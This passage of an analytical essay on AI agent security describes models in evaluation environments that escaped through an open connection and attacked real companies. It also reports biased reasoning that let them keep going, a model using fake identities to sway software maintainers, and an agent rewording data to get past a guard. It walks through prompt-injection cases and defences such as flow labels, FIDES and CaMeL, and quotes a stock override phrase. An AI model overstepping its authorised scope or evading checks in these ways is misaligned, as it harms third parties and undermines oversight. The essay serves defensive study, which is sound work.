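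The mismatch between the prompt and the environment mattered as well as the setting. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the environment, and the statement in the prompt was false only because the environment didn't match it. That statement gave Claude a reason to treat any real system it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Such an instruction remains correct even if somebody has left a connection open.

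Anthropic also listed other contributing conditions. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. The prompts left out which systems were off limits. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. By the end of August, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It then introduced a classifier that can block an attempt to leave a test, and required partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

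### What Anthropic found when it looked again

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what Claude believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

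The new assessment included something close to a removal test. Anthropic restarted the models from points within the recorded runs and edited the evidence in front of them. If a false belief had been responsible, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The results differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, kept taking offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
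- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had described milder forms of both before these incidents, so the standard predates them. By Anthropic's own account, the environment and the model both fell short, and other components may have too.

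The second fault was much harder to find than the first. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, partly because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within bounds. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In a replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the replica really was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

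Mackie's idea of a causal field explains how both of Anthropic's diagnoses can be right. Someone who compares these tests with properly sealed ones will name the open connection as the cause, because that is what differs between them. However, Irregular says that models attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that most runs in the affected environment stayed inside it. The open connection can't explain why a few of the runs that had it went wrong and the rest didn't. That explanation must involve the model's behaviour, or circumstances such as a target the model couldn't reach.

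### The same fault at four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Over the next eight weeks, other developers disclosed similar cases from Irregular's tests. EDRM (2026), an organisation for legal-data professionals, reports, with a caveat about the sourcing, that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its evaluator. OpenAI disclosed a case separate from the one at Hugging Face. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google came last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

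Irregular says these cases are all part of one issue and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces them to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web domain that its background check had missed. That fits the first of Anthropic's incidents but not the other two, since Anthropic says each of the three came from a different scenario. All three do share the open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of wording its report to make several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

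Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would raise questions about what models can do, while one misconfigured environment raises questions about how suppliers are managed. As evidence about test environments, the four disclosures are close to one case because the developers shared a contractor, so they don't show that four companies independently made the same mistake.

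The incidents are stronger evidence about models. Four developers trained their models separately, and when a way out was open, some of those models took it and attacked real systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that his company made an error and the models then compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

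OpenAI and Anthropic each say that a misunderstanding with Irregular left a connection open while their models were told it was closed. A single misunderstanding could have been a slip in one conversation, but the recurrence suggests that Irregular and its customers had no reliable way to agree on how a test was set up. Leveson would treat this as a missing control between organisations, which closing the connection would not fix. Irregular now plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers.

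The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used made-up identities and tried to influence people who maintain public software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. A misconfiguration contributed to the harm in Irregular's tests, but models can also go beyond their task when their access is set up as intended.

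### The cases compared

| Case | Conditions needed together | Departure from specification | Cause named by the owner | What changed | Pattern elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outsider's email, private data, a way out, failed safeguards, a compliant model | Arguably the safeguards | Command injection in Copilot | Microsoft repaired its service | Similar attacks on about a dozen products |
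| GitHub leak | Public issue, access to private code, ability to publish, no effective approval, a compliant model | None in the server; the model is debatable | No statement reported | Advice to restrict access | Same three abilities in Cursor and Jira |
| Cursor and Jira | Outsider's ticket, local files, web requests, a compliant model | No tool; the model is debatable | No statement reported | Snyk extended its scanner | Same three abilities in the GitHub case |
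| Anthropic's tests | Open connection, false statement in the prompt, no stated limits, no live monitoring, a model that kept going | The environment and, on later analysis, the model | First misconfiguration, later also misaligned behaviour | Isolation checks, live blocking, rules for partners | Three other developers that used Irregular |
| Meta's and Google's tests | Open connection, a model that attacked real systems | The environment; the models are debatable | Meta named a misconfiguration by its evaluator | Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs | Same contractor's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

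The component view is strongest for the tests run with Irregular. In those tests, a specific setting was wrong, a simple check would have found it, and the right setting would have prevented the harm. These cases count against the no-fault claim if it is meant to cover all breaches, and Anthropic's later findings only add a second fault.

The Cursor and Jira case supports the path view most strongly. The tools belonged to different companies and worked as designed, and a scanner that left out some of them missed the danger. The GitHub leak supports the path view a little less strongly, because some users could have narrowed the agent's access without losing anything they needed. Which view EchoLeak supports depends on whether Copilot counts as one component or several.

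No case fully proves that an incident can happen without a faulty component. In the GitHub and Jira cases, every component except the model appears to have met its specification. Whether the model did too depends on what its developer had promised, as with the mail assistant.

We can't tell from these cases which kind of breach is more common, because disclosed incidents are not a random sample. Invariant Labs found the GitHub leak with a scanner built to find toxic flows, and Snyk Labs wrote about Cursor and Jira while announcing a feature that detects such flows. Companies that look for dangerous combinations will find more of them than of anything else, and companies rarely write publicly about an ordinary wrong permission that someone noticed and corrected.

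The public record also depends on which companies choose to disclose incidents. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, as Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's case became public six weeks later. After the first two disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures add less evidence of a pattern than their number suggests because they involve the same contractor.

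Many breaches probably go unnoticed. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

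## Whether changing one component can remove the risk

Investigators can disagree about what caused a breach and still agree on how to prevent a repeat. The attacks on GitHub's server and on Cursor each needed three abilities at once, and removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. These cases show that one change can stop one attack. They don't refute the claim that no local fix removes the risk, because a system's owner also has to consider attacks that nobody has tried yet.

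### One path and many paths

A single path, such as the one behind the mail assistant's leak, always has a local fix, because removing any step it needs breaks it. But suppose the company extends the assistant to read messages from a web form as well as the inbox, and to search internal documents as well as customer records. Data can leave by mail or through an image URL in a reply the assistant displays. If every source can combine with every store of private data and every exit, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

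| Change | Paths left | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside images | 4 | Some pictures in replies |
| Remove the sending tool | 4 | The ability to answer mail |
| Block outside images and remove the sending tool | 0 | Both of the above |
| Remove the lookup tool | 4 | Answers about customers' accounts |
| Remove the lookup tool and the document search | 0 | Most useful answers |
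| Stop reading mail and the web form | 0 | Its whole purpose |

A path survives as long as one source, one store and one exit remain, so the company has to remove both sources, both stores or both exits. More generally, let Pᵢ be the set of components path i needs, and R the set the company removes. The removal blocks every path if R shares at least one component with every Pᵢ. Removing a single component is enough only if every path needs it.

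Halving the number of paths may not halve the number of leaks, because an attacker can switch to another path. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a security gate for agents, reports a possible case. In one deployment, the number of attack chains that worked by reading data rose from three to eight after a restriction on running commands. The paper doesn't have matching before-and-after counts for the same attacks, so the rise is only a hint that attacks moved from running commands to reading data.

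All eight of the assistant's paths include both the model and the harness. If developers can improve either one enough, the claim that no local fix can remove the risk does not hold for this system.

### Repairing the model

According to David C, SQL injection, an attack on databases, was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. After a decade of leaks, website developers made it rare with better defaults and methods.

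He doubts that prompt injection will follow the same course, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. He also distrusts filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" the attack. Developers can make attacks rarer and less harmful. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

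*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) presents a similar argument as a theorem. It assumes that trusted instructions and outside text reach the model in one stream, and that the model can tell them apart only by their content. Under these assumptions, some text from an attacker will make the model treat data as an instruction "with non-zero probability". Markers that identify a trusted speaker don't prevent this, because they are also text and an attacker can imitate them.

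Bhattarai and Vu's proof is only a sketch, and its main step, that an attacker can forge anything a model recognises by content, is very close to the conclusion. The conclusion is also weak, because a model that obeyed one hostile message in a billion would satisfy it, and most companies would gladly accept that rate. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce attacks and that not every system will be breached, and deny only that training can provide a guarantee.

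OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy cut GPT-5-Mini's average failure rate on robustness tests by more than half. If the extended mail assistant improved by as much, all eight paths would become harder to use, whereas removing the sending tool would leave four of them as easy to use as before. But even after the training, an attacker who found the right words could still use any of the eight. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly beaten detectors that try to separate instructions from data.

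Some attacks contain no instruction for the model to resist. Suppose a stranger writes that a customer's address has changed, wording the message as the real customer would. When an employee later asks the assistant to send that customer an invoice, the assistant follows only the employee's instruction, but it uses the new address.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to such cases. Let P_L be the distribution of everything a check reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the check accepts the value in the record. If the check has only the text to go on, then:

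p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.1, a check that accepts 95% of genuine address changes must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine messages perfectly, the distance is zero and the check accepts both equally often. This limit also applies to more intelligent models, because the text lacks the information they would need. The company has to get that information elsewhere, for example by verifying who sent the message.

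### Labels that travel with the data

The harness can record where text came from, even though the model can't verify it. David C likes a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Information-flow control is a more precise version, in which the harness labels data, carries the labels along with it and checks them before an action.

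Kolluri and colleagues cite Denning's 1976 work for this use of labels. The labels form a lattice, so they are ordered from less to more restrictive, and any two have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data made from two inputs gets the join of their labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses data labels with two parts. One part records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and combining trusted with untrusted data gives an untrusted result. The other part lists who may read the data, and only people on both lists may read the result of combining two pieces of data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two.

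In the original mail assistant, the labels would develop as follows:

| Step | Label on the new text | Label on the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the assistant to answer a message | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone may read it |
| The inbox returns the stranger's message | Untrusted; staff and the stranger | Untrusted; staff and the stranger |
| The lookup tool returns a customer's record | Trusted; staff and the customer | Untrusted; staff only |

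The last label is the join of the two before it:

(U, {staff, stranger}) ⊔ (T, {staff, customer}) = (U, {staff})

The model issues a call to send the record to the stranger, and the harness checks the call against two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if everything that led to it is trusted. The permitted-flow rule permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The call breaks both rules, so the harness refuses it. The record stays inside the company even if the model followed the stranger's instructions completely and all three tools worked as specified.

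A company can require a call to satisfy both rules or, as Kolluri and colleagues do for tools that send data out, accept a call that satisfies either. If a customer asks this assistant for her own invoice, a reply containing the invoice breaks the trusted-action rule because her message is untrusted, but it satisfies the permitted-flow rule because she may read her own record. Requiring both would therefore stop the assistant from doing its job.

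Costa and colleagues point out that the permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent injection by itself. A stranger could still make the assistant mail a record to someone entitled to see it, which would be annoying but not a leak. For an action such as deleting a record, the company would apply the trusted-action rule, and the harness would refuse any deletion the model requested after reading a stranger's mail.

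Labels can also quickly become too restrictive. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to deal with the whole day's messages, and the first two come from different customers. Staff and the first customer may read the first message, and staff and the second customer may read the second. Once both messages are in the context, only staff may read anything derived from it, so the harness will block every reply to a customer. Using a separate run for each message, as suggested earlier for applying the composition theorems, would avoid this.

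### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces the problem by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES then fills in the contents, which keep their own label.

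Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise three messages and send the summary to a colleague. The main model can't write the summary without reading the messages, so a second, isolated model writes it instead. The isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable. The main model then sends the contents of that variable to the colleague. A stranger's instruction in one of the messages could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a tool call.

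Other tasks require the main model to use information from a message. If the employee asks it to carry out the tasks on a list, it can't plan without seeing the list. It can open the variable, but then its context takes on the variable's label. It can instead send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, and a company may let such an answer influence an important action even when it comes from untrusted text. The company would have to limit the number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

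FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which is a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers the direct movement of data but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choices. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about a secret. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from making any publicly visible change after reading a secret.

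With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With the policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding data wasn't enough without the checks.

Hiding data was valuable mainly because it let the system complete more tasks while policies were enforced. Under those conditions, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With no policies enforced, FIDES's extra machinery made it perform 6.3% worse than the basic design. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well handle variables better.

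CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also keeps untrusted data in variables. It extracts the order of actions from the trusted request and uses capabilities to limit where data can go. Kolluri and colleagues describe the main difference as that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the model open a variable, subject to the restrictions that follow. No message can therefore add a lookup to CaMeL's plan, whether it comes from a stranger or a customer. That is a serious limitation for an assistant that has to work out what each correspondent wants.

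### Getting the lost tasks back

Kolluri and colleagues, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers, report that strict policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to the defences, because an undefended agent gets credit for a task even if it took actions that a careful company would have required a person to approve.

They therefore count approvals. TCR@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k actions that need approval because the policy doesn't permit them automatically. Suppose an agent can finish eight tasks out of ten, but three of those eight each include one action that needs approval. Its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@1 is 80%. Earlier studies in effect compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with an undefended agent's TCR@1.

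On this measure, even basic flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, does better because it has access to the policies. It can see the label on its context and what each tool requires, and it must justify opening a variable before it does. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, another benchmark, it needed no approvals, but every task there can be planned without looking at untrusted data.

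Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to endorse data instead of individual actions. An agent that reads an email containing ten tasks might otherwise need ten approvals. If the user endorses the email, its contents become trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. But one careless answer then does more damage. An employee who endorses a stranger's message without noticing a hidden instruction removes the untrusted label that would have stopped the leak. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve the actions in successful runs, so their results don't show how often people would endorse something dangerous.

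In *SafeFlow*, a trusted verifier does a similar job. It can raise the trust level of content after checking that it is safe and relevant to the task. Agents can also earn more trust through a record of good behaviour. Any such mechanism lets some blocked tasks go ahead, but an attacker who fools the verifier also gets past the labels.

### Guards that check risky actions

Other researchers add a guard that checks an agent's consequential actions just before it takes them, without redesigning how the agent plans. Zheng, Li and colleagues built one after their experiment with approved skills that conflict. It checks where data came from, whether someone authorised the action, and whether the authorisation covers this target. It applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses GPT-5 to interpret ambiguous text.

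One addition to the harness cut violations by about 90%, from 235 of 360 runs (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%), without changing any skills. The test covered 72 recruiting tasks with five models, after the attacker had added skills. On matched tasks that included the required authorisation, completion fell only slightly, from 66.67% to 65.00%.

The guard probably accounts for less of the reduction than these figures suggest. There were 211 fewer violations, but the guard correctly blocked a risky action in only 115 runs, about 83% of those in which an agent attempted one. In another 221 runs, the agent took no effective risky action, including 70 of the 72 runs with Qwen3.6. The guard's earlier responses may have steered agents away from risky actions, or many of these runs may have been harmless anyway. The comparison reused the unguarded runs from the main experiment, and repeating both conditions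 several times would help show which explanation is right.

Leaks were the hardest violations to prevent. With the guard in place, 11.67% of the runs designed to test for leaks still violated policy, compared with 5.00% for unauthorised changes and 3.33% for unauthorised programs. The overall number of completed tasks changed little, but the effect varied by model. Qwen3.6 completed more tasks with the guard, while DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3 completed fewer and accounted for all 12 runs with a mistaken block. The test covered one harness and one field of work, so it is too early to assume that the guard would disrupt tasks this little elsewhere.

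AGATE makes its decisions without a language model. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues designed it for cases like a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value, which is really a server's password, from a file into a public internet record. AGATE first checks whether the operator or an actual approval authorised the call. An approval covers only the exact details of one request, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If a document claims that the user has already approved something, AGATE does not treat that claim as approval.

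AGATE separately compares outgoing text with short fragments of what the agent has read. This comparison caused problems in ordinary work. AGATE denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. The researchers attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of content and two to misleading matches between file names. The eighth correctly applied the configured rule. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, so six out of 11 is not the task failure rate.

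An agent also got past AGATE's comparison, which looks for copied text and so misses paraphrases. In a test with a simulated mailbox, a forged note claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete messages permanently. AGATE denied a request because of where its data came from, but the agent then rewrote the details and called the deletion tool successfully. Rewriting wouldn't help in FIDES, where whatever the model produces carries the label of everything in its context. For the same reason, though, FIDES restricts text that has nothing to do with the secret, so it will block some harmless messages.

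AGATE's denials also depended on the operator's settings. When the operator declared 22 tools as permitted, five of AGATE's 28 denials were for lack of authorisation, compared with 11 of 19 when the operator declared none. These figures count denials rather than attacks prevented, and the researchers didn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do with no tools declared.

### Gaps between defences

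Adding a second defence to an insufficient one can still leave a gap, because a request can change after it is approved. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that passes through several checks. A policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", a short name for a supplier. An adapter, which converts requests from one format to another, replaces the short name with an attacker's bank account number and signs the result. The signature is genuine, the payment tool is on the approved list, and the payment matches the permit issued for it. The last check cannot detect that the gateway approved a different recipient.

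The adapter is faulty or compromised here, so the case doesn't support the no-fault claim, but it does show that the gateway and the final check can both work correctly and still miss the fault. Zheng and Yang propose requiring evidence with every change. A trusted directory signs a statement that "merchant 9" corresponds to a particular account, and a verifier compares that statement with the request before and after the change.

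They tested 32 kinds of fault in four fields of work, which gives 128 combinations, with 20 versions of each:

| Checks in place | Combinations contained, out of 128 | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved tools | 0 | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 4 | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks where data came from | 20 | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 24 | 81.3% |
| Gateway and permit together | 44 | 65.6% |
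| The full CONTINUITY system | 128 | 0% |

The strongest incomplete set of checks therefore let harm through in 65.6% of attacks. That figure is the 84 combinations that the gateway and permit didn't cover, divided by 128, so a different list of faults would have produced a different figure. These were conformance tests, which check whether software enforces the rules its designers wrote down, and they involved no language model. Zheng and Yang, who founded ZAST.AI, the company behind the system, say their results don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

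The tests are more useful for showing how much the checks depend on one another. Removing the check on where each value came from reopened 24 of the 128 combinations. Leaving one route to the outside world unchecked also reopened 24, and removing the check for repeated use of a permit reopened eight. Removing only the check that prevents a component from increasing its own authority made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults.

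Fei and colleagues found a failure that arises between two mechanisms even when both work correctly. The first is Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and lists the actions the agent may take. The second is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as though the user had written it.

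In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user didn't ask for one. The harness then compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and allows the payment.

A more careful summary doesn't solve the problem. Advanced models often flagged planted instructions when they wrote summaries, but they rarely flagged a false account number written as ordinary data. In another test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. The policy based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another, while the policy based on the user's own words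 never permitted it.

Progent normally writes one policy per session, but the researchers had changed it to write a new one for each request. Using one policy per session avoids this failure, but the agent then completes only 12% of later tasks instead of 68%. They also tried two simple repairs. When they told the summariser to leave out account numbers and similar details, Progent still permitted the attacker's payment in 41% of banking runs. Moving the summary out of the user's place in the conversation also removed the user's earlier request, so a later request to pay could leave the recipient unspecified.

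Their successful repair still gives the agent the summary, but it gives Progent only the user's own messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. If any message is missing or out of order, Progent permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs with the agent reading the summary, no attacker's action succeeded, and the repair withstood all eight adaptive attacks tried against it. This is good evidence against the general claim that no local fix can work, although the change that worked was to a connection and not to the summariser or Progent alone. Even with the repair, somebody still has to verify who wrote a document if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account that document names.

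### Whether a missing rule is a misconfiguration

These defences work by enforcing rules about where data may go. Someone who blames faulty components could therefore reply that if the mail assistant had no such rule, the company misconfigured it by failing to set one.

The failure is a misconfiguration if that word covers the policy of the whole system. The company should have decided who may receive a customer's record and had a way to enforce that decision. But it doesn't follow that one of the components was misconfigured. The sending tool could enforce a rule to send mail only to approved addresses, and failing to do so would be a fault in that tool. It couldn't enforce a rule to send each record only to people entitled to read it, because it receives text and an address but no information about where the text came from. For the sending tool to enforce that rule, the lookup tool would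 have to label the record, and the harness would have to preserve the label while the model rewrote the contents.

The compaction failure raises the same difficulty. The harness was arguably at fault for presenting a summary as the user's words, and the researchers fixed the problem there. The summary did help the agent continue its work, as intended. The danger arose when someone added a defence that treated the summary as proof of what the user wanted. There was no rule for how the summary and the defence should work together, so whoever combined them was in the best position to write one.

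Once a company adopts flow control, the harness's specification requires it to carry and check labels, so a harness that drops a label is faulty. Somebody also has to assign the labels correctly. If an employee marks the public web form as a trusted source, strangers can influence the assistant's actions without triggering the trusted-action rule. That would be a misconfiguration even in the narrow sense, and a reviewer could find it by looking at one label.
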